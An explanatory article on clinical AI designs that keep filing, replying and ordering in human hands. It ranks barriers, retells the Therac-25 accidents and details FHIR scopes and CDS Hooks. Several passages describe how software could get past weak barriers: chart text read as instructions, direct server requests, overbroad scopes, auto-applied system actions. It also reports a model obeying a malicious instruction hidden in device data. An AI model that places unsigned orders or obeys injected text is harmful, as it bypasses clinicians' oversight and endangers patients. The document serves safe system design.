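# Clinical AI systems in which certain actions can only be taken by humans

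## What it means for an action to be impossible for the software

In clinical software, a human-only action is an action in a patient's care that the system lets only an authorised person complete. An AI component may do most of the preparation, such as reading the chart, drafting an answer to a patient's question, sorting the day's test results by urgency or proposing a blood test. Its output is a draft that has no effect until a person signs, sends or files it. Descriptions of such systems often include an assurance that the AI cannot act on its own, but the basis for that assurance can vary widely. One product may have no connection through which the software could change anything, while in another the only obstacle is a sentence in the model's instructions.

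Most of these actions take place in the medical record, the electronic system that holds a patient's results, notes, messages and orders. A doctor who wants a drug given or a scan booked enters the request there, and other people act on it.

### Filing, replying and ordering

Filing makes a note, document or test result a final part of the medical record. A laboratory result usually arrives in a clinician's inbox as an open item. The clinician reads it, decides whether to act on it and files it, which often also marks it as dealt with and removes it from the inbox. If software files a raised potassium level that nobody has read, the result stays in the chart, but nobody has a reason to look for it. Other clinicians treat a filed note as an account of what happened, copy parts of it into their own notes and base treatment on it. If the note is wrong, a later correction does not reach the people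 who have already relied on it.

A patient may act on a reply within minutes by stopping a tablet, doubling a dose or deciding not to go to the emergency department. The clinic can send a second message, but by then the patient may have acted on the first. A reply also closes the patient's question in the inbox, much as filing closes a result.

An order is an instruction for others to carry out, such as a request for a test, a drug or a referral. A drug order goes to a pharmacist and then perhaps to a nurse who gives the dose. Anyone with the right authority can cancel it in the record, but this works only if nobody has acted on it yet. The people who carry out orders do check them, but they also tend to assume that whoever placed an order had a reason.

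The case for reserving these actions for humans is that an error in any of them spreads quickly, and filing and replying also remove the prompt to look for the error. But the barrier that prevents the software from acting wrongly can also delay necessary actions, and a result that waits all weekend for a clinician's click is a hazard.

### Where a barrier can sit

An AI system might propose a repeat potassium test under a rule that the request may reach the laboratory only after a clinician signs it. Designers can put that rule in at least seven places, which differ in how much has to go wrong before the AI completes the order by itself.

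The weakest safeguard is an instruction telling the model to propose orders but never place them. The model still has a working connection to the ordering system, so only its compliance prevents it from placing an order. It can fail to comply if it misreads the situation or treats wording in a chart document as a new instruction.

An interface restriction hides or disables the button that places the order. It stops anyone who works through that screen, but an AI can bypass it if it has another way to place the order, such as sending a request directly to the server. Software that communicates by such requests doesn't use the button. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on controlling what programs and users may do, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that many systems of the time had features that prevented mistakes, perhaps well enough that any breach was likely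 to be deliberate. They still thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided security.

At the next level of protection, the application's code checks that a clinician has confirmed an order before passing it on. The application usually has permission to place orders, so the server would accept any order it sent. The AI could place an unconfirmed order only if the check had a bug or some part of the program could reach the server without going through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" addresses the second possibility by requiring the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are least likely to have thought about it.

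Under a permission restriction, the server that holds the record controls whether the AI can take an action. The AI has its own account or an access token (a digital pass that specifies what a program may read or change), and the server rejects an order if that account or token lacks the right to place it. A misbehaving model can then get the order through only if someone has granted it too broad a right or let it run under a clinician's account, or if the server's check is faulty.

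The fifth possibility is a credential that only a person holds, such as a fingerprint, a code from a phone or a physical key. Even an AI that has been granted too many rights cannot complete the order unless a person lends it the credential, leaves a session open after using it or stores it where software can reach it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of arrangement separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box with two keys. When different parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the box. A person can still use the credential without reading the order, which meets the requirement that a person act but may leave the patient no better off.

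When the write path is absent, the AI has no connection through which it could change the record. It receives a copy of the data and shows its proposal on a screen, and a clinician who agrees types in the order. The AI could place an order only if somebody built a connection or opened one by accident, for instance by installing the AI on a workstation where a clinician is logged in to the record.

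The strongest barrier is a physical interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands, such as a circuit that cuts the power when a door opens. The AI can get past it only if the device breaks or somebody removes or bypasses it. Interlocks suit machines that move, heat or irradiate. A message to a patient has no physical state to block, so the strongest barrier a designer can offer for filing and replying is to give the software no write path.

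This ranking is based on which failures must occur together for the software to take an action reserved for humans, not on measured reliability. In practice, a carefully administered permission can be safer than a credential that half the ward shares. Designs also combine barriers, but a second barrier adds little if the same mistake defeats both.

In every line of the ranking, the AI can complete the action if certain things fail. The lists of these things differ in length and in how likely each item is to fail. The claim that software cannot place an order therefore means that it cannot do so unless something on its list fails, and the claim is only as reliable as that list. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why nobody can be confident that such a list is complete. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require showing that every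 threat had been anticipated. They add that concentrating on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

### The Therac-25

The best-documented medical example of a faulty list predates clinical AI by decades. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays for deeper ones. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence.

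AECL had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French company. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience. The hardware could run without the computer, and it kept its own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The Therac-25 relied on the computer from the start, and AECL decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protections. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20.

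In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis in the form of a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained, although safety now depended mostly on the software. It gave a probability of one in a hundred billion to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and, as Leveson and Turner note, did not justify the number.

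The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative* reports that hospitals were told the Therac-25 had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was "virtually impossible". When the first victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was not possible. After the third accident, in Yakima, Washington, the manufacturer, AECL, sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury.

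The most instructive accident is the fourth, which happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986 and which Leveson and Turner reconstruct almost keystroke by keystroke. The operator had made the common mistake of typing "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, and she pressed the key that turned it on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She was used to such interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed. The machine had in fact already fired on the patient, and he was getting up from the table when it fired again. He had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had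 received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the accident.

The cause was a timing error between two routines that ran at the same time. One read the treatment mode and set the beam's operating parameters, and the other positioned the turntable, which puts the right equipment in the beam's path. The first routine treated data entry as finished once the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen. If an operator then went back and corrected the mode within the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, the beam stayed set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons. The software did not check that the two settings matched. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and it was found only after a second patient at Tyler had received a fatal dose and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had practised typing as fast as the operator.

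The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived. New students edited the settings in unusual ways, and after the accidents in Tyler, Borger found that certain editing sequences triggered the bug that had killed patients in Texas. On the older machine, hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on. Because the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers and never hurt anyone, nobody had traced it to the software. The interlocks protected patients but also hid the evidence that the code was unsafe to reuse without them.

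A second bug caused the last accident, at Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the position of a beam component only when a counter was not zero, and each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter. According to lecture notes from UT Austin, the counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could fire the full beam with the turntable in the wrong place. The University of Washington's *Software Can Kill* records that the patient was due to receive 86 rads in total and that he died in April.

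By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, no longer believed that AECL could find every bug. It declared the machine defective in February 1987 and, according to Leveson and Turner, required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected too much radiation, whatever the cause. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that a code inspection found no faults in two other functions but did not provide much confidence in them, so AECL retrofitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The refitted machines returned to use, and *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) reports no known further accidents with them. That record cannot show how much the interlocks contributed, because there were only eleven machines and the software was corrected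 at the same time. The blown fuses in Chicago are better evidence because the same bug occurred there on different hardware.

Leveson and Turner attribute the accidents to several causes, including engineering practice, the failure to follow up early reports and the reuse of code, so the case does not simply show that hardware is good and software bad. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, and that there will always be another bug. Added protections can even do harm if people trust them too much. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later said they had not suspected an overdose in 1985 because AECL had just installed the extra safety devices.

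Turning on the Therac-25's beam was already a human-only action. An operator had to press a key for every treatment, and operators pressed it in all six accidents. They had real authority over the beam but were acting on wrong information. The screen confirmed settings that the machine did not have and reported an underdose after a massive overdose. At Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators cannot be made responsible for checking unless they have some means of detecting errors. In a retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that designers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and still blaming operators for errors that the operators had no way to see.

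The comparison is limited because a simple circuit can measure a dangerous dose of radiation, but no circuit can tell a wrong order for potassium from a right one. Barriers in a medical record therefore tend to block a whole kind of action, such as any order without a clinician's signature, and leave the clinician to judge whether each order is right.

### Safe design first, and no more rights than the job needs

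Two older bodies of thought give general reasons for preferring the strong end of the ranking, and one comes from medical-device safety. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, gives manufacturers three options for controlling a risk. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, published by the British standards body BSI, lists them in order of preference. The first is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as one where nobody can touch live electrical parts. Where that is not possible, the manufacturer adds protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. Where those do not reduce the risk enough, it gives users warnings, instructions and training. The European Union's law on medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to follow the same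 order.

In clinical AI, omitting the write path comes closest to safe design, while restricting permissions is a protective measure. A notice telling clinicians to check every draft before they sign belongs in the last category, with warning labels. This is a concern because many systems rely on clinicians' attention for most of their safety case.

The order of priority does not by itself require the strongest barrier. The regulation asks manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and what is possible depends on what the device is for. A system meant to place routine orders, for example, cannot do so without a write path. According to BSI, the standard also requires manufacturers to check that a control does not introduce new risks, and they may weigh the benefit against any remaining risk that they cannot practicably reduce. If clinicians have to confirm hundreds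 of trivial items a day, the confirmations may become a hazard because people stop reading them.

The other argument is the principle of least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for computer security. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage that an accident or an error can do. It also shortens the investigation when a right is misused, since fewer programs could have misused it. By this principle, a system that only drafts notes should not have the right to sign them, even if its makers are sure that it would never use that right.

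A related principle, fail-safe defaults, is that the server should block every action that isn't on a list of permitted ones. If an action is left off that list by mistake, the AI can't do something it should be able to do, and someone reports the problem the same day. If the server instead allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions, an omission would let the AI do something it shouldn't, and people might not notice in normal use.

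The principle of least privilege limits a program to the permissions its job requires, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of what that job should be. Someone who thinks software should renew routine prescriptions can accept the principle in full and give the software permission to renew those prescriptions and nothing else. Deciding whether to let the software act at all requires evidence about errors, delays and the quality of human checking.

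### Review before, after or not at all

A barrier determines which actions the software can complete. The timing of human review is a separate matter, and most combinations of the two are possible. In prior review, a person checks and approves each action before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a person checks all actions, or a sample of them, after they take effect. Some systems have no routine review, and people see only the cases the software passes to them.

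In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinctions under the names "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "automated". In the systems they call automated, people still resolve the cases that meet set criteria for escalation. Poursoltan and colleagues do not see greater automation as inherently the goal, and they think prior review may remain the right arrangement permanently for many applications.

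Prior review has an obvious advantage when an action cannot be undone, but its value depends on whether the person really checks. Reviewers may approve by reflex because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that this is hard to see in the data, because clinicians who barely edit the drafts they receive may be getting good drafts or may not be reading them. They also cite a study showing that human reviewers make mistakes. AI models extracted quality measures from hospital charts, and nearly half of their disagreements with human abstractors turned out to be human errors. That figure covers only disputed cases, so it does not give an overall error rate for either side, but it suggests that a human check can introduce errors as well as remove them.

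Retrospective review suits actions that people can undo. For systems of this kind, Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether reviewers detect errors "while corrective action remains possible". The same delay before review may be harmless when software files results but too long when it orders drugs. A reviewer who finds the next morning that software wrongly filed a normal cholesterol result can reopen it. If the software wrongly ordered a dose and a nurse gave it the previous evening, the reviewer can report the error, treat the patient and change the system, but cannot withdraw the dose.

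### Four questions for each case

"The AI cannot place orders" may mean that the interface hides the order button or that the server rejects order requests from the AI. These barriers can fail in different ways, so the first thing to establish about any such system is where it blocks the action. Marketing language rarely makes this clear.

Whether an action is impossible for the software also depends on who can change the barrier that blocks it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with an imaginary user, O'Hara, and a file. To know whether O'Hara could get at the file, one has to ask whether he has access now, whether he could change the rule that governs access, and whether he could change who may change that rule. In a hospital, a local administrator may be able to change the permissions on the AI's account, and the vendor's next update could widen them. A barrier that one person can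 lift by changing a setting is weaker than its technical description suggests, though it may also be more useful if the hospital later has good evidence for letting the software do more.

A reviewer's ability to use the final say depends on what the reviewer can see. The Therac-25 operators had the final say over every treatment but could not use it, because nothing on their screens showed the fault. A clinician who reviews a drafted reply without seeing the patient's recent results is in a similar position, though usually with less at stake.

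An audit log is a protected record of who or what did which action, when, and with which data. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 asked AECL for a printed audit trail and learned that the machine lacked the memory for one. Memory is no longer the obstacle. Leveson observed in 2017 that the difficulty had moved from collecting data to making sense of it in time. Logging is a poor substitute for prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder considered systems that reliably record a breach instead of blocking it, and noted that designers seldom used them because a clever enough intruder can undo the traces. Even an accurate log may not establish that a human took an action. It can show that a clinician's account approved an order at 14:02, four seconds after the draft appeared. Whether anyone can tell from the log if the clinician read the draft, or if the software itself made the click while the clinician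 was logged in, depends on what the designers chose to record.

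## Ordering: access permissions and draft orders in the medical record

Suppose a patient's potassium result comes back slightly raised on Monday. An AI component that can read the chart finds that the patient takes a drug known to raise potassium, and it proposes repeating the blood test on Wednesday. Whether the AI could get the test done without a doctor's signature depends mainly on what its access token permits and how the server treats unsigned orders.

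### How a program gets its token

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging health data between programs. It divides the medical record into typed entries called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, a drug order is a MedicationRequest and a request for a blood test is a ServiceRequest. Programs get permission to use these resources through SMART on FHIR. The standards body HL7 publishes both, and the rules for permissions are in its *SMART App Launch*, currently at version 2.2.0.

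In the potassium example, the doctor opens the AI application from inside the patient's chart. The record passes the application a launch code that ties it to the doctor's session. The application sends this code to an authorisation server, along with a list of the permissions it is requesting, which the standard calls scopes. The server returns an access token and a list of the scopes it has granted. The patient's identifier comes with the token, and any patient-level scope applies to that patient only. The application attaches the token to every request, and the server that holds the record checks it. Some products also involve the user in the decision. For example, Medplum's FHIR server lets the user select or deselect individual scopes during authorisation.

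Tokens expire, but an application can request the ability to renew them, either for as long as the user stays online or, with the `offline_access` scope, after the user has left. A program that runs without a user, such as one that monitors every new result in a hospital, gets system-level scopes under a policy the hospital sets in advance.

Each scope for health data has a level (one patient, everything the user can reach, or the whole system), a resource type, and up to five letters, which stand for create, read, update, delete and search.

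| What the AI would be able to do | Scope |
|---|---|
| Read and search one patient's results | `patient/Observation.rs` |
| Read and search the patient's drug orders | `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` |
| Create a request for a blood test | `patient/ServiceRequest.c` |
| Create such requests and change existing ones | `patient/ServiceRequest.cu` |
| Do anything to any resource that the logged-in user could | `user/*.cruds` |

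With only the first two scopes, the AI can work out that the potassium test needs repeating, but the server will reject any order it tries to place. This permission restriction holds whatever text the model generates.

Access scopes can permit more than intended. An asterisk in a scope covers every type of resource the server offers now and every type it adds later. The authorisation server may also grant something different from what the program requested. HL7's list of possible replies to a request for access to a patient's allergies includes read and write access to everything about that patient. Older scopes use the words `.read` and `.write`, and HL7 warns that a server could misinterpret `.read` as the letters r and d and so grant a right to delete. One table of examples in the specification mistakenly gives `patient/*.cruds` as the scope for reading all available data about a patient,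 although that scope also permits creating, changing and deleting. A developer who copied that line would give write access to an AI that was only supposed to read.

A scope also can't give a program more access than the underlying permissions allow. An application that holds `user/*.cruds` may order tests if the doctor who launches it may do so, but the server should refuse if a student without that right launches it. The same AI may therefore be able to order tests in one session but not in the next. HL7 says that a server may return "403 Forbidden" for a write that the scope appears to allow, because the record system also applies its own rules. Neither SMART nor the core FHIR standard describes those rules, so a hospital has to learn about them from its vendor or by testing.

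### When a request becomes an order

A ServiceRequest in the record can be a proposal, a plan or an order, depending on its intent field. HL7's *CodeSystem request-intent* (2026) defines a proposal as a suggestion from someone or something that does not intend to make sure it happens, and it authorises nobody to act. A plan includes the intention to make sure the action happens but does not authorise others to act, whereas an order does.

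A separate status field records how far the request has progressed. Its values include draft, active, on hold, completed and revoked. HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest*, part of the working build of FHIR's next release, describes an active request as an authorisation to perform the service. It also mentions decision-support software as a possible source of proposals, so the standard can already represent what the AI does in the potassium example.

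The AI's suggestion could enter the record either as a proposal or as a draft order. The two might look identical on the doctor's screen, but different rules apply to what happens next. HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows*, a guide still at the ballot stage, lets a system change an order from draft to active or create one that is active from the start. A resource's intent is fixed, however, so a system may not rewrite a proposal as an order and must instead create a new resource that refers back to the proposal.

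FHIR flags the status and intent fields because each changes the meaning of everything else in the request. A laboratory system that checked the status but not the intent could treat an active proposal as an order.

HL7 treats even an active order as only an authorisation. It becomes actionable when it carries a particular tag, when a separate resource called a Task requests its fulfilment, or when a message or operation implies that someone should fulfil it. Designers can add another check at this step, but they also have to monitor permission to create Tasks, because an AI with that permission could create one that points to its own unsigned draft. The laboratory's system would then have to detect that the order was not active.

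### Reading only, drafting orders, or storing proposals

The simplest design gives the AI a read-only token. The AI reads Monday's result and the drug list, and the application shows the AI's proposal in a panel beside the chart. A doctor who agrees opens the ordering screen, finds the test, enters it and signs. As with any permission restriction, an unsigned order can reach the laboratory only if the token's scope is too wide, the server's permission check is faulty, or the AI can use a clinician's login.

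Copying proposed orders by hand takes the doctor's time and can introduce errors. This is trivial for one potassium test but a nuisance for an admission that needs fifteen orders, where a tired doctor may pick the wrong item from a long list of similar tests. Some doctors will skip a proposal that they would have accepted with one click.

If the AI can write draft orders, nobody has to copy orders into the record by hand. The AI creates a ServiceRequest with the intent "order" and the status "draft", which appears in the doctor's list of orders awaiting a signature. The doctor checks the order and signs it, usually with a click in a session that is already open (the signing rules for controlled drugs are stricter). The record system then changes the status to "active" and notifies the laboratory.

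The scope `patient/ServiceRequest.cu` permits an AI to activate orders as well as draft them, because it covers creating requests and changing them, including their status. Removing the right to update does not solve the problem, since an order can be active when it is created. Holding orders as drafts until someone signs them protects the patient only if the server also rejects any request carrying the AI's token that would change an order to active or create one that is already active. Without that rule, one wrong request from the model is enough to authorise the test, and whether the laboratory then acts depends on how the record system passes on active orders.

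A SMART scope can include a search filter that narrows it. HL7's example limits reading to laboratory observations. A hospital might want to limit the AI to writing drafts in the same way, but HL7 is still seeking agreement on which filters servers should commonly support. A filter could also fail when the AI changes an existing order. If the server checked only the version it already held, it would find a draft and let the AI activate it, so the server would have to check the new version as well.

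A hospital can check these permissions in a test copy of its record system. A tester uses the AI's token to send an active order, then to create a draft and try to activate it. The server should refuse both the active order and the activation. Both attempts are worth repeating inside a batch, which is a set of requests sent together. HL7 says that servers should validate a batch by the requests it contains. A server that checked only the outer wrapper would let those requests through unchecked, which Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to prevent.

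A draft order stored as a ServiceRequest has a requester field for the party who initiated the request and is responsible for activating it, which can be a practitioner or a device. A program that writes the whole resource also fills in this field, so unless the server checks it against the access token, the order could name a doctor who never saw it.

A third option is to keep proposals in a separate store. The AI can write to this store but can only read the medical record. The doctor opens the potassium proposal in an ordinary session, edits it if necessary and signs it. The doctor's session then creates a new order that refers back to the proposal. An unsigned order could be created only if someone had mistakenly given the AI permission to write orders, or if the component that turns proposals into orders ran without the doctor. That component deserves most of the scrutiny because it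 can create active orders. If it accepts instructions from the AI's side, the separate store offers no protection.

The access permissions also have to separate proposals from orders. If both are ServiceRequests on the same server, the scope that lets the AI create a proposal also lets it create an order, and the hospital again depends on a rule about one field, the intent field. Putting proposals on a different server or using a different resource type for them avoids this.

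The proposal store follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because a forgotten setting leaves the AI unable to do something, whereas forgetting the extra rule for draft orders leaves it able to order tests. The store also keeps both the AI's proposal and the order the doctor signed, so a reviewer can see how often doctors changed the proposals.

None of the three designs helps if the doctor signs an order for the wrong test, and a design that makes signing effortless may make that mistake more likely.

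FHIR also has a code for orders that nobody signs individually. A reflex order is an authorisation that software generates from an earlier order and its first results. HL7's examples include one for free T4, a thyroid hormone. The doctor who ordered Monday's potassium test could similarly have signed an order to repeat it if the result exceeded a given level. Software would then place the second order within limits the doctor had already approved, and the patient would not have to wait for someone to open the inbox.

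This is a good precedent for people who think clinicians click too much, because it shows that a human can make one decision in advance for a whole class of cases. But it only works if someone can write down the condition beforehand. An AI that proposes the test after weighing the drug list, the kidney function and a line in last month's clinic letter is not applying such a condition, and the doctor who signed on Monday did not approve its reasoning.

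### Suggestions that a user accepts, and actions that need no user

An AI can also get its blood test into the record without permission to write there. HL7's *CDS Hooks* describes how a record system can call outside decision-support services at set moments, known as hooks, such as when a clinician opens a patient's chart or is about to sign orders. The record system sends the service some context and may also send an access token. In HL7's example, the token lasts 300 seconds and only permits reading patient details and observations.

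The service replies with cards for the record to display. For the potassium patient, a card might have a one-sentence summary and a button labelled "Order repeat potassium". The button is linked to a suggestion that contains a complete ServiceRequest and an instruction to create it. If the doctor presses the button, the record, not the service, creates the order. The doctor can also ignore the card or dismiss it, with or without a reason.

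The same reply can contain a second list, called `systemActions`. Its entries have the same form as the action behind the button, but the record does not show them on a card and may apply them without any action by the user. If the service put the potassium order in this list and the record was set to apply every entry, the record would enter the order without a click. The service's token would still be read-only, so a vendor could truthfully say that its AI has only read access even though the AI's orders took effect in the record.

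HL7 leaves it to the record system whether to apply such actions, so the safeguard fails only if the record's configuration does. A hospital that examines only the AI's access token would miss that failure.

System actions are useful for things that no doctor needs to approve. HL7 added them in version 2.0, according to its change log, and the specification's examples are modest, such as updating an order for an MRI scan. Proposed wording for HL7's guide on insurance coverage uses them to attach coverage requirements without user intervention, a step where a doctor's approval seems unlikely to benefit the patient. But the only permitted types of action are create, update and delete, with no separate category for harmless annotations. A record could accept updates to a coverage field and refuse everything else, but someone has to configure it that way.

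Suggestions that wait for a user are safer, but less safe than they look. One suggestion can contain several actions, and selecting it selects all of them. Each action has a plain-language description, but the record does not have to show it. A doctor could therefore press "Order repeat potassium" and also delete an existing order without seeing any mention of the deletion. The record may also preselect a suggestion that the service marks as recommended. HL7 lists dangerous suggestions and advice based on outdated data among the risks of this arrangement. To prevent dangerous suggestions, it relies largely on vendors and hospitals to vet each service and keep a list of those they allow.

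The record can send the service a report of whether the user accepted or overrode a card, and when. It sends no report if the user ignored the card. A report that the user accepted the potassium card doesn't show whether they looked at Monday's result first.

HL7 says the official version of CDS Hooks is 2.0.1, a standard for trial use. Version 3.0.0 is still in preparation but largely final, and HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) lists its planned release.

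### A device gateway with no way to write

Clinicians have less time to catch a mistake with bedside devices, because a wrong ventilator setting acts on the patient directly. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a program that connects such devices to AI agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. The program communicates with the devices through SDC, a standard for networking equipment in operating theatres and intensive care, and with the agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that AI applications use to find and use data and tools.

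An agent connected to the gateway can read lists of devices, measurements and alarms. To propose a change, it can only call a "dry-run" tool. Suppose it proposes setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45 per cent. The gateway checks that the figure is within the allowed range of 21 to 100, that the data behind the proposal are recent and that its policy permits such a proposal. It then replies that the proposal is acceptable, that a human would have to approve it and that nothing has been executed. If a human approves the proposal, the gateway records the approval but still does not change the ventilator's settings.

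Gerlach and Fischer built this limit into several parts of the program. The gateway will not load a configuration that enables writing. The component that communicates with the devices has functions for finding and reading from them, but none for operating them. This puts the design near the strong end of the ranking in the previous section, because it relies on the absence of a write path, not on a permission that someone could widen. That may change, since the architecture diagram already marks where a controlled write path could be added.

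The property they tested has a short formal statement. Let W(q) be the number of device operations that a request q sets off. For every request q that an agent can make and every device d,

W(q) = 0 and state of d after q = state of d before q.

The first half is the actual boundary. Only a controlled test can check the second half, because a real patient's heart rate changes on its own while the agent is reading it.

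The tests covered requests for twelve readable resources and seven tool calls, and the counter of attempted operations stayed at zero. A search of the 17 source files that face the agent found no forbidden call. Fourteen further sequences tested how the gateway handled alarms and missing, outdated or wrongly ordered data, and all gave the intended results. Gerlach and Fischer do not claim that this is a proof. They tested without a physical device or clinical network, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the code or the computer it runs on.

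The gateway ties each proposal to the version of the device data it is based on, and nobody can approve the proposal once that version changes or the proposal expires. This rule would be worth copying for orders based on blood tests, because neither draft status nor a signature by itself makes an outdated order lapse. If a second potassium result arrives on Tuesday and is normal, the draft order based on Monday's result should lapse, or at least be reviewed again.

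Gerlach and Fischer also tested how well language models read the data. Five models each did 28 combinations of task and scenario three times and passed 414 of the 420 cases. Two models had failures. In all three repetitions of one task, GPT-OSS 20B wrote that no alarm was active but set a data field in the same answer to indicate that one was. A display that used only the field would have reported an alarm that did not exist. GPT-4.1 mini gave a correct answer but indicated in a field that it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the data. A conventional program with no language model passed all 28 combinations, so using a language model for simple questions about alarms only adds a chance of error.

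These mistakes could not reach a device, because the gateway would have blocked the operation whatever the model did, but they could still reach a nurse. Gerlach and Fischer point out that a model error can produce a misleading summary without opening any channel for operating a device, and that preventing writes is a different requirement from interpreting clinical data correctly. Of these two requirements, their tests address only preventing writes mechanically. No model missed an active alarm in the main test, but a summary that missed one would be dangerous if staff had come to rely on it and looked at the monitor less often.

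The same holds for the AI with the read-only token. If it leaves the raised potassium result out of its summary, the doctor may never order a repeat test. No permission setting prevents that, and the log would show that the doctor read the summary and placed no order.

### Draft orders on the market, and free ordering in a simulation

Oracle Health and Epic, both major makers of medical-record systems, introduced order drafting as a commercial feature in February 2026. A hospital can infer from the word "draft" that a clinician is supposed to sign the order, but not whether the server would refuse an unsigned order, since an order in draft status and an entry in a separate proposal store can look the same on the screen.

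An outside application needs a SMART token to access the medical record, and the hospital can look up the token's scopes. When the same company makes both the record and the AI, the AI may reach the ordering system by internal routes that those scopes do not govern. The hospital would then have to ask the vendor what account the AI runs under, whether the server would reject an active order from that account, and who can change those settings.

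MIRA, a research system developed by a team led by Jakob N. Kather at TU Dresden, had no such barrier. The team published its results in *Nature* in June 2026. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how MIRA evaluated medical information, ordered tests by itself and prepared decisions on diagnosis and treatment in a simulated hospital information system. According to the EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre behind the project, it could also prescribe drugs, order imaging and procedures and decide on admission. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that it had more than 85,000 options across eleven tools.

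The researchers ran MIRA on 574 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The cases covered eight diagnoses, including pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A second AI agent played the patient, and Nature Asia reports that its answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. The researchers compared MIRA with ten physicians on 311 of the cases. MIRA's diagnoses were more accurate than those of the physician groups, and TU Dresden describes its treatment decisions as safe and in line with guidelines.

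This result supports the case for letting software do more. If doctors must sign orders because they are better at choosing them, a system that chooses better on the same cases weakens that argument. MIRA did so using GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already outdated when the paper appeared. However, the ten physicians came from internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology, so the comparison does not show how MIRA would compare with specialists in emergency medicine.

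The simulation also made ordering easier than it is on a ward. A clinician had already questioned each patient and written down what seemed to matter, and the simulated patient answered from those notes. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and leave out medicines they bought at the pharmacy. Past records contain results only for the tests that were done, so they cannot show what an unusual order would have found. Every patient had one of eight conditions, whereas an emergency department also sees many people with other conditions or with nothing serious.

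Orders in a sealed record have no real-world consequences either. If MIRA had ordered an unnecessary potassium test, nobody would have drawn the blood, and the test would not have delayed a laboratory's other work. A dangerous prescription would have lowered its score. In a hospital, a pharmacist might have caught that prescription, or a nurse might have given the dose, and the simulation can't show which would have happened.

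A test of 574 cases is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if none of the cases had contained a dangerous order, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 574, or about one in 190, by a standard rule of thumb for 95 per cent confidence. A busy emergency department may see 190 patients in a day. A doctor's signature might catch some of these errors, but MIRA's results can't show how many, because the system placed its orders without a signature.

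In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre has a similar reservation about MIRA and a second system published with it. He calls both significant technical advances but describes them as research developments, not systems in use in real hospitals. Kather compares AI agents to an aeroplane's autopilot, which takes over routine work from professionals.

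The read-only token makes it possible to gather better evidence while keeping the barrier. An AI could read live charts and record the orders it would have placed, while doctors work as usual without seeing its proposals. Gerlach and Fischer plan a similar sequence for devices. They would start with read-only testing on real networks, then have clinicians try out approvals that execute nothing. Writing to devices would come later, as a separate step with its own safeguards. For the potassium patient, such a trial would show whether the AI proposed the repeat test before the doctor did. If only the AI proposed the test, its result would remain unknown because nobody would have taken the blood.

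## Prescribing controlled drugs: a signature that software cannot give

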